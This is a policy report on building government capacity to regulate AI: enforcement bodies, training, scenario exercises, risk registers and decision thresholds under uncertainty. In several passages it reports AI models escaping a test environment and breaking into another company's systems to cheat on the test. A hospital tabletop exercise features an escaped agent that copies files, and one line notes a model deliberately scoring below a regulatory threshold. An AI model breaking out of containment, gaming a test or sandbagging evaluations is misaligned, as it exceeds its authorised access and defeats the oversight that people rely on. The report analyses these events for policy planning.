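*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found that by September 2026 only Bulgaria and Iceland still lacked a defined structure for enforcing the Act. It counted 72 bodies with duties under the Act across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Part of the apparent improvement may come from better counting, because Cabas Arráiz searched national laws and found authorities that were missing from the Commission's lists. The count also shows only that an authority exists, and an authority may have just one lawyer, who also has other work such as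 handling telecoms complaints.

Two thirds of the 30 countries split the work among existing regulators, such as data protection agencies and financial supervisors. Splitting the work makes sense for judging whether an AI system treats borrowers fairly, because a financial supervisor already understands banks. But a country with five AI engineers and five regulators may end up with one engineer in each, and nobody to check that engineer's work. A small state would probably do better to keep its engineers in one team and lend them to whichever regulator has a case.

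### Parliamentary science offices

Some parliaments employ researchers to advise legislators. Marcelin's note on missing contact points, for example, came from the European Parliament's research service. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings on scientific subjects for members of both houses.

The best-known office of this kind was the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972 under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Its staff wrote more than 700 reports on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. Critics complained that the reports took too long and duplicated other work. After the Republicans won both houses, Congress closed the office in 1995 by ending its funding, which saved a little over $20 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending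 for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that now does some similar work.

Taxpayers fund legislatures' research offices, so their researchers aren't trying to sell a product or win a campaign. But the offices depend on the politicians they advise. Researchers who remember that the US Congress defunded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 might avoid a conclusion that would anger the majority, or set out the arguments on both sides when the evidence clearly favours one.

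### Secondments and fellowships

A regulator that can't afford to hire an engineer may be able to borrow one from another employer. American agencies can take staff from universities and non-profit organisations for up to two years at a time, and the agency and the home employer agree how to split the salary. Fellowship programmes also place specialists in government and often pay them.

Two fellowship programmes in Washington show why it matters who pays. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics accused the programme of exaggerating distant dangers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI fellows in the Senate with support from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, and critics accused it of giving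 the industry influence over its own rules. Politico reported on both programmes in 2023.

A sponsor can influence policy through its choice of fellows, without telling them what to think. If a foundation chooses people who are worried about extinction, it brings that concern into Congress even when each fellow is independent. Secondees may also be reluctant to offend an employer they expect to return to.

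Permanent staff also bring loyalties from earlier jobs. Transformer named early AI Office hires who came from Google and the British institute, and a senior member of the British institute had worked at OpenAI. Excluding such people would leave regulators with hardly anyone who has seen a frontier model being trained. Regulators would do better to publish who pays each fellow, keep secondees away from cases that involve their employers, and fund a few places from their own budgets.

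### Courses, and UNESCO's work with supervisors

Companies also run courses for officials. In July 2025 the British government announced that Google Cloud would help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital skills by 2030. Such a course may be a good way for officials to learn how to use AI at work, but it is less likely to cover how to investigate Google.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, trains people who supervise AI. Its project with the Dutch digital infrastructure authority, RDI, has produced a training toolkit, lessons from practice and a case study of software that decides unemployment benefits, all available for download (RDI, 2025). Supervisors learn more from working through a benefits case than from a lecture on ethical principles, because they have to decide which documents to request and what would count as a breach.

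In UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, suggests that a new supervisor begin by naming someone to lead oversight and building an organised library of cases. A larger authority can add a monitoring unit and a network of outside experts, and those with the most resources can monitor AI systems in real time. Almost any country could afford the first step, and the library could use the incident categories described earlier.

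UNESCO also launched a global network of AI supervisory authorities in June 2025, as Media Rights Agenda reported in *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. It presented the network to officials in Gabon in March 2026, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026). UNESCO also runs a six-month programme for officials in Africa and small island states, who work with mentors on a real problem from their own country. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says they apply UNESCO's methods for assessing AI's ethical effects and a country's readiness for AI.

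The European Union pays for the project with the Dutch authority. It also supports an ITU course on data governance, according to Digital Watch's *Global data governance efforts expand as UNESCO supports policy capacity*. The EU would like other countries to adopt rules like its own, so a Gabonese official should check whether a lesson is good practice anywhere or only follows from a law that doesn't apply in Gabon. Some contributing think tanks have donors with their own interests. The Tony Blair Institute, for example, has received large sums from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud company Oracle.

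UNESCO can count how many officials attend the training. To find out if the training works, it would also have to check whether those officials later handle cases better than colleagues who didn't attend.

### Briefings by companies and campaign groups

AI companies give some of the most useful briefings because they know things that nobody else does. When Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board arranged to hear about Mythos from Anthropic, no other organisation could have told him as much. But a company chooses what to include in its briefing. A company that warns officials about its model's dangerous abilities is also advertising its capability, and may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

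Campaign groups also choose what to include. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes Uuk's newsletter on the AI Act. Transformer's article on the AI Office quotes Uuk saying that slow hiring is concerning, and discloses that the institute donates to the article's publisher. Virkkunen's own figures confirm that the safety unit is small, but an official who reads both the newsletter and the article has less independent evidence than two unconnected sources would provide.

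Officials can accept these meetings and also send the same written questions to the company and to one of its critics, asking both what evidence would change their minds. If officials record who attended and who paid the attendees, a colleague can later check whether the office heard from only one side.

### Does evidence change what officials do?

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested this with local politicians in Brazil, where mayors have a lot of control over local policy. Their first experiment involved 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. Participants estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's skills in their own municipality. They then learned where researchers had evaluated a similar programme and how many children took part, but not the result.

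Participants had to bid to see the result. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and named the most tickets they would give up. The computer then drew a number at random. Anyone who had offered at least that many tickets gave up the number drawn and saw the result, so nobody gained by bidding less than the result was worth to them. The number was usually zero, so 80–90% of participants saw the result whatever they had bid. This let the researchers measure the result's effect on people who weren't especially curious.

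Participants bid the equivalent of about $36 on average. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. Participants gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but apparently less than they should have. The four studies ranged in size from 123 to 4,667 people. If the studies were otherwise alike, the largest one's margin of error would be about a sixth of the smallest one's.

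The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described studies showing that the letters work, and the mayors received a printed summary. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each municipality whether they used such letters.

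In the group without an invitation, 32% of municipalities did. Attending the session raised the chance by ten percentage points. However, only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. If the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, the average effect of inviting a mayor was

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points,

or about 33 more municipalities among the 881. That is still impressive for a session shorter than most committee meetings. Anyone planning a course for AI regulators should use the smaller figure, because some of the people they invite won't come.

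The research findings may not have caused the whole effect. Some mayors may have just learned that reminder letters existed, or started thinking more about unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues found no increase in another common tax policy, which is evidence against the second explanation. They also acknowledge that a recommendation without the research might have worked just as well.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran related experiments with policy professionals, many of them at development bank workshops. They asked participants to predict a programme's effect, showed them evidence and asked again. Like Hjort and colleagues, they found that participants paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Participants also responded more to good news than to bad, but Hjort and colleagues didn't find this in Brazil.

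These results apply only partly to AI. A reminder letter is cheap, brings in money, and can be adopted by a mayor without going to court, whereas restricting a frontier model is expensive and the company will probably challenge it. Several trials had shown that the letters worked, but regulators seldom have even one trial of an AI policy. Expecting a ten-point effect on a decision to restrict a model is therefore probably too optimistic.

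The experiments are a better guide to small, practical steps. A briefing on chatbots and teenagers could end with the script for the test conversations described earlier, so that staff could start testing the following week. Officials probably also neglect precision when they hear about AI research, since this neglect appeared among different officials looking at different programmes. An official who hears that AI gave novices "no significant benefit" in a laboratory may not ask whether the trial was large enough to find one, so the person giving the briefing should tell them.

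### A scenario exercise, step by step

In scenario exercises, governments have people play roles in an invented crisis. These exercises can show officials what a briefing can't, which is how they would behave with an hour to decide, three ministries on the phone and half the facts missing. Here is an exercise for the four officials from the first section.

In the exercise, the consumer regulator, the labour ministry official, the head of the sovereignty office and the national security adviser each play themselves. Two organisers play the foreign AI company and its government. Each player gets a page of private information. The person playing the company knows that an AI agent has escaped from a test, but answers only the exact question asked.

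Everyone then reads the same starting facts. It is a Tuesday morning in winter. Eleven hospitals use the company's model to draft discharge letters, and the ambulance service uses it to translate emergency calls. The country has no contract with another supplier.

The organisers introduce new events, known as injects, as the morning goes on:

| Time | What the players hear | What only the organisers know |
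|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Two hospitals find an unknown program copying files | It is the company's escaped agent |
| 9:40 | The company says that it has stopped an agent that left a test | A second copy is still running |
| 10:20 | A newspaper blames a hostile state | There is no evidence for this |
| 11:00 | The company's government orders it to cut off all foreign users at noon | The order will last 19 days |

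After each event, the players have 15 minutes to agree on a decision. They write it down with their reasons and their estimate of the chance that the agent is still active. At 9:40, the answer to "Have you stopped the agent?" is "yes", so players need to ask a more specific question, such as "How many copies did you find, and how did you search?", to learn about the second copy.

The security adviser wants every hospital to disconnect the model at once, but that would leave the ambulance service without translation. The labour ministry official offers to find interpreters but can't get them before the afternoon. At 11:00, while they are still arguing, a foreign government makes the decision for them.

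In the review, the organisers reveal the right-hand column. Players judge their decisions by what they could have known at the time, since a sensible decision can still turn out badly. They then write down what they lacked that morning, such as a list of services that use the model, an engineer's phone number or interpreters on call. Each item gets an owner and a deadline, because otherwise the players will probably change nothing.

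### What exercises achieve

The research organisation RAND developed its "Day After" exercises in the 1990s, at first for nuclear crises. Players deal with a future emergency, then return to the present and decide how to prevent or prepare for it. In its "Day After AGI" series, they act as senior American national security officials. One scenario begins with cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and the players can't tell whether a state, a criminal group or an AI system outside human control is responsible.

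Intelligence Rising is a game that simulates years of events rather than a single morning. Teams play governments and AI companies, and in each round they decide how to divide their effort between more capable AI, safety and diplomacy. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described lessons from 43 games. They observed that races between teams were destabilising, that teams often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal.

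These lessons come from the people who designed and ran the games, and players will find racing dangerous if the rules make it so. The games are therefore weak evidence about what real governments would do, though they may still teach officials to ask how an agreement would survive cheating.

In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable and safe AI becomes, who controls it, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. Officials can check whether a planned policy, such as a retraining scheme, would still work in each one. Such scenarios need regular updating. In one, for example, AI disappoints, which looked possible in 2023 but looks very unlikely at the end of 2026.

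Organisers often measure satisfaction by asking participants afterwards if an exercise was useful, and people who have spent a day on one tend to say yes. None of the three organisations appears to have published a comparison between officials who took part and similar officials who didn't, so the effect on later decisions is unknown.

Organisers could measure it with the Brazilian researchers' method. They would invite a random half of the officials who apply, then compare a year later how many offices in each half had, for example, a tested backup for an AI supplier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 42%, they would need about 365 officials in each half, even if everyone invited came. Few countries have that many people working on AI, but the 72 bodies that Cabas Arráiz found could nearly reach the total of about 730 by sending ten each.

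A smaller study could use a more sensitive measure. Six months after the exercise, everyone in the study would write a briefing on the same unfamiliar incident, and judges who didn't know who had taken part in the exercise would mark the briefings. About 130 people would be enough to detect a moderate difference in marks between the two groups.

### From an alarming headline to half a page

Imagine that on 28 July 2026 a minister reads that a rogue AI has escaped and is attacking companies. The minister wants to know by lunchtime whether the country's hospitals are safe. Staff in the national security adviser's office find Stan's article, published that day, which calls the Hugging Face break-in the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. They might write this:

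| | Briefing for the minister, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should hospitals cut the internet access of AI agents built on OpenAI's models until the company answers our questions? We recommend yes. Chatbots that only write text can stay on. |
| Finding | During a test, two OpenAI models got out of a closed environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They did this to cheat on the test. |
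| Source | OpenAI has confirmed it, which is credible because the admission embarrasses the company. We have not seen its logs. |
| Confidence | Above 95% that the break-in happened. About 5% that an agent in one of our hospitals does something similar this year. The second figure is our judgement and nobody has measured it. |
| Strongest dissent | Our 5% may be far too low. A model that breaks into a company for a better test score could do the same to finish an ordinary hospital task. On this view, hospitals should switch the agents off completely. |
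| What would change our view | If a second company reports an escape, or a hospital agent contacts an unknown computer, we would recommend switching the agents off. If outside experts trace the break-in to a fault in that one test, we would recommend restoring access. |

The decision comes first because the minister may read nothing else. The confidence row separates the claim that the break-in happened from the claim that hospitals are in danger, which the headline combined. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The 5% is invented for this example, and a real office would also largely be guessing that day. Writing the figure down still helps, because a colleague who thinks it should be 30% can object quickly.

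The briefing includes the dissent in its most persuasive form, which is a case for more caution than the staff recommend. If the only critic quoted had thought the incident trivial, the staff's recommendation would have looked like the cautious choice.

The staff also left out the word "first", which they might have had to correct in September after the news about RubyGems. The word would have made the briefing more dramatic without helping the minister decide.

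On 31 July, three days after the date on this briefing, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. A second company's report was an obvious warning sign to watch for, though the right sign is easy to choose with hindsight. The minister's staff would already have known what to recommend, and could have spent that Friday finding out how many hospitals had agents to switch off.

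## Comparing unlike risks and deciding on incomplete evidence

The minister's briefing covered one danger, but a government has to address all of them from a single budget. The consumer regulator wants to test how chatbots treat teenagers, the labour ministry wants to pay for training, the sovereignty office wants a second AI supplier, and the national security adviser wants to protect hospitals from runaway agents. A sovereignty score of 58, an employment shortfall of 19% and a 3% forecast of extinction have no common unit, so officials can't simply rank them. Many governments put their risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, but this works better for floods than for AI. It is often easier to work out how likely a harm would have to be to justify a particular measure.

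### The grid of likelihood and impact

A national risk register lists the emergencies a country should prepare for. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk on the grid gets two scores from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25% and 5 means more than 25%. Impact scores range from minor to catastrophic and cover deaths, lost services, economic damage and several other harms. Planners score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. A pandemic caused by an unknown disease gets 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

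The likelihood scores look comparable, but they cover different periods. Planners look two years ahead for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change quickly, and five years ahead for everything else. If a cyberattack and an accidental failure each have a 2% chance of happening in any one year, the chance of the cyberattack over two years is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%,

which scores 3. The chance of the accident over five years is

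1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%,

which scores 4. A reader of the grid would think the accident more likely, although it isn't.

### How Britain's register treats AI

The British government distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which do their damage over many years. It counts AI and climate change as chronic, and keeps chronic risks off the grid. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* explains that scores for probability and impact work less well for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. It uses scenarios instead, and maps how 26 chronic risks affect one another and the acute ones. AI still influences the grid indirectly, because the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse. For example, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

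This treatment suits a slow decline in junior hiring much better than it suits an escaped agent, which could break into a hospital as suddenly as a flood. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) didn't promise this in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, but said that the science and technology department had a separate AI risk register that included such scenarios. The guide published in July doesn't list loss of control among the country's most significant risks, so a hospital planner who relies on it could easily miss the possibility.

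### What the grid hides

Slow harms have no obvious place on a grid of events. If a country's firms hire 500 fewer graduates a month than before, 30,000 people will have missed out on these jobs after five years without a single emergency.

The grid also doesn't show links between risks. Suppose two public services each have a 5% chance of failing. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If both services run on the same AI model and fail exactly when it does, the chance is 5%, but each service's position on the grid is the same.

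A single score also can't show who suffers. A loss of €10 million could cost ten million people €1 each or 1,000 families €10,000 each. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* describes a review group that looked at harm to vulnerable people for the 2023 register. The review helps planners, but anyone who sees only the grid still can't tell which families would bear the loss.

Very unlikely disasters can land in the same corner of the risk matrix even when they differ greatly. A one-in-1,000 chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1 for likelihood. The top impact score has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed thousands would score the same as one that killed hundreds of millions. Planners would probably never score human extinction, because they leave out highly unlikely extremes.

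Some researchers have tried to put very different AI harms on one scale. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports a survey in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% if governments and companies carry on as usual. MIT Sloan describes the catastrophic risks as far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk.

The study's definition of catastrophe makes this hard to interpret. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Dividing the financial threshold by the death threshold gives $100,000 per life, whereas American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. One estimate in the section on catastrophic risk put the world's losses from cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year, five times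 the study's financial threshold. A minister who hears "10% chance of catastrophe" may picture a million deaths when the experts had a large financial loss in mind.

The experts' answers are also hard to add up. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

If they were mostly the same disaster under different names, it would be closer to 10%.

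### How likely is likely enough?

A regulator deciding whether to pay for a safeguard doesn't need to rank every risk. Suppose a runaway AI agent in the country's hospitals would cost €1,000 million. A monitoring system costs €10 million a year and would avoid half of that loss. On average, the system is worth buying if

probability × loss × share of loss avoided > cost.

The threshold is therefore

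10 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5) = 2% a year.

The four imaginary experts from the section on catastrophic risk gave probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. If those are yearly chances of this accident, the experts would choose differently:

| Yearly probability | Average loss avoided | Gain after paying for monitoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.5 million | −€9.5 million | Don't buy |
| 1% | €5 million | −€5 million | Don't buy |
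| 10% | €50 million | €40 million | Buy |
| 30% | €150 million | €140 million | Buy |

That section also combined the four answers in three ways, which gave 10.3%, 5.5% and 2.6%. All three are above the 2% threshold, so the regulator can buy the system without deciding which method is best. At a price of €20 million, the threshold would be 4% and the decision would depend on the method.

The share of loss avoided deserves as much attention as the probability of an accident. If the monitoring system missed so many runaway agents that it avoided only 5% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 20%. In a few weeks, a regulator can test how many agents the system catches by releasing harmless ones in a copy of a hospital's network, but it may never learn the true probability of an accident.

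### When more evidence is worth buying

Officials who are unsure often ask for another study. Whether they should depends on whether its result could change what they do.

Imagine that the regulator trusts only the two middle experts and thinks each is equally likely to be right. Its own estimate is then 5.5%, and the €10 million system brings an average gain of €17.5 million a year. A perfect study would reveal which expert was right. Half the time it would confirm 10%, and the regulator would buy the system and gain €40 million. Otherwise it would confirm 1%, and the regulator would keep its money. The average gain is now

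0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = €20 million,

so even a perfect study adds only €2.5 million a year.

A real study makes mistakes. If this one picked the right expert 80% of the time, a reassuring result would still leave the estimate at

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

That is above the 2% threshold, so the regulator would buy the system whatever the study found, making the study worthless for this decision. Waiting six months for the result would forgo an average gain of about €8.75 million, because the hospitals would be unprotected in the meantime.

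If the system costs €27.5 million, buying it and not buying it come out equal on average, so a short wait costs nothing. An alarming result from the same imperfect study would raise the estimate to 8.2%, at which the system would bring an average net gain of €13.5 million a year. Half of all results would be alarming, so the study is worth about €6.75 million for each year the regulator can use it, and the regulator should pay for it before deciding whether to buy the system.

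If the system cost €60 million, even the expert who estimates 10% would reject it. The regulator should then look for a cheaper safeguard rather than buy the system or study the question further.

### Precaution and regret

These averages treat a loss of €1,000 million as 100 times as bad as a loss of €10 million. That is reasonable for a country rich enough to absorb both losses, but not for harm that nobody can undo. Precaution means acting against such harm before there is proof. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992, says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

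*Big bang, low bar* argues in part that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. If the loss in the hospital example were ten times larger, the threshold probability would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

Precaution stops being useful when officials treat the possible loss as unlimited, because the threshold for acting then falls to zero and any measure is justified, however expensive it is and however weak the evidence. Precautions also cause harm. Switching off the model that translates emergency calls protects the ambulance service from a runaway agent but leaves callers waiting for an interpreter. Precaution is therefore a better argument for measures officials can reverse, such as disconnecting agents for a week, than for a permanent ban.

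Another approach is to minimise regret, the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. Suppose hospitals could also remove their agents altogether, which would cost €100 million a year and avoid the whole loss. With monitoring back at its original price of €10 million, the regrets in millions of euros are:

| | True chance 0.1% | True chance 10% | True chance 30% | Largest regret |
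|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Monitor the agents | 9.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Remove the agents | 99 | 40 | 0 | 99 |

Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, and the regulator can work this out without deciding which probability is most likely. But the result depends on which probabilities are on the list. If the most worried expert says 60% instead of 30%, the maximum regret from monitoring rises to 210 and removing the agents becomes the better choice. Anyone who can add one extreme probability to the list may therefore be able to determine the policy.

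Officials can use the same approach with scenarios that have no numbers. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the British scenarios from the previous section. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five new ones range from slow progress with little disruption to rapid progress with strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". A backup for the emergency line would be useful in all five, because a supplier can fail even if AI progress is slow. A large retraining scheme would be much harder to justify in the slow scenario.

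### Rules agreed in advance

Governments can also decide how to respond to evidence before it arrives. A rule might require every hospital to disconnect its agents within an hour if an agent in any hospital contacts an unknown computer. The order would lapse after seven days unless the minister renewed it.

Such a rule saves time. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that several American measures took over a year to get from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. It is also fairer to set the standard of evidence before anyone knows which company will fail to meet it.

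The people who write the rule have to choose how many mistakes to accept. Take a rule that applies if a model completes a simulated attack at least once in ten runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would set it off with a probability of

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%,

while a model that succeeds 20% of the time would escape it about 11% of the time. If the consequence is another week of testing, both errors are tolerable. If the consequence is a ban, officials should insist on many more runs.

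A rule can also stay in force after the measurement it depends on becomes outdated, as began to happen with the training thresholds in the first section, and a model may deliberately score below the threshold. So each rule needs a review date, and someone outside the company should check the results that determine whether it applies.

### How much evidence should a rule require?

The people who disagree most about the evidence dilemma often have different kinds of rule in mind. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue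 that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules that make companies register models, assess risks and report incidents.

They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they find openly racist answers more readily than subtle associations. And a good record is weak evidence about a danger that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

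Companies may even avoid creating the evidence. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. If companies had to record dangers, they would no longer gain this advantage by keeping quiet. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, from whistleblower protection to records of computing power. By February 2025, the EU had at least partly adopted 14 of them, while Britain had adopted only one by setting up its AI institute. California and New York have since passed the laws described earlier.

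Casper and colleagues were replying partly to Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that the risks behind "highly committal policy" should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Bommasani's group wants regulators to look at marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The laboratory trial with novices measured this added risk. The group also notes that health officials usually expect trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts.

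Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose, and they compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s. The ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison doesn't show this either, because it draws only on a danger that turned out to be real. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after it caused cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label while research continued. Scientists later concluded that the finding didn't apply to people, so the label was a much less harmful mistake than a ban would have been.

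In practice the two groups support many of the same policies. By 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were recommending tests before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They also acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. The threshold calculation helps explain the agreement. Even a small chance that a reporting duty will reveal something important can justify it because the burden is light, while a ban is a heavier burden and needs a higher probability of harm, a larger loss or better evidence that it would work.

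### Early rules and large firms

Critics of early regulation reasonably worry that mistaken rules will last. A company that has hired staff and bought software to comply with a rule may defend it long after it has stopped being useful. Late rules meet resistance too, since a hospital that has built its work around an AI agent will not want to give it up. Giving a rule an expiry date helps with the first problem, because legislators then have to justify keeping it.

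Early rules can also favour large firms. If compliance costs €2 million a year, it takes 0.01% of revenue from a developer with revenue of €20 billion, but 40% from one with revenue of €5 million. The larger firm might welcome the rule. California and New York reduce this problem by applying some or all of their duties only to large developers, but a small company could still train a dangerous model.

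Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are a light burden and that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is more convincing for the leading developers than for small ones. They answer the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws by saying this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators. They say less about the work this creates for regulators. If every developer sends in a 200-page report, the AI Office's small safety unit has to read them all before they can serve as evidence.

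### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics believe that concern about existential risk draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, though *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords, and adds that wealthy countries' fear of extinction can make them overlook suffering in the global South.

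*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested part of this claim. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious the outcomes were.

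Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The adjustment was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass an unadjusted 5% test by chance even if none were true. The larger third experiment found no drop, so the earlier one was probably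 a fluke.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary people forget about discrimination or lost jobs, but it doesn't show how a regulator's work is affected. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a regulator's engineer who spends the week on an escaped agent has no time that week to test a companion app. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't settle the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

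### Which risks official documents cover

Government documents give some indication of which AI risks get official attention. Hung and colleagues examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, and counted how many mentioned each of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy and how many set out governance measures in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
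|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |

Discrimination appears in these documents more than twice as often as runaway AI, so fear of runaway AI does not seem to have crowded out present harms. The neglected risks include both present and future ones, such as harm to jobs and the environment, AI pursuing its own goals, and concentration of power, which is one of the four routes to catastrophe described earlier. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write most about risks that fit existing kinds of regulation, such as privacy and computer security.

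The 272 experts typically rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the documents that covered fraud mentioned the sector. That figure may understate the attention finance gets, because the collection mostly leaves out general laws, and banks already have to comply with many of those.

The counts are approximate because an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents, and MIT warns that such models tended to find coverage of a risk wherever a document used governance language. The collection includes proposals that never became law, and it ends before the break-ins of summer 2026. It also can't show what officials would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction.

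A regulator could learn more about distraction from its own timesheets than from a survey of newspaper readers. If staff spent fewer hours on chatbots and teenagers after the July break-ins while complaints kept arriving at the same rate, that would suggest the break-ins had distracted them.
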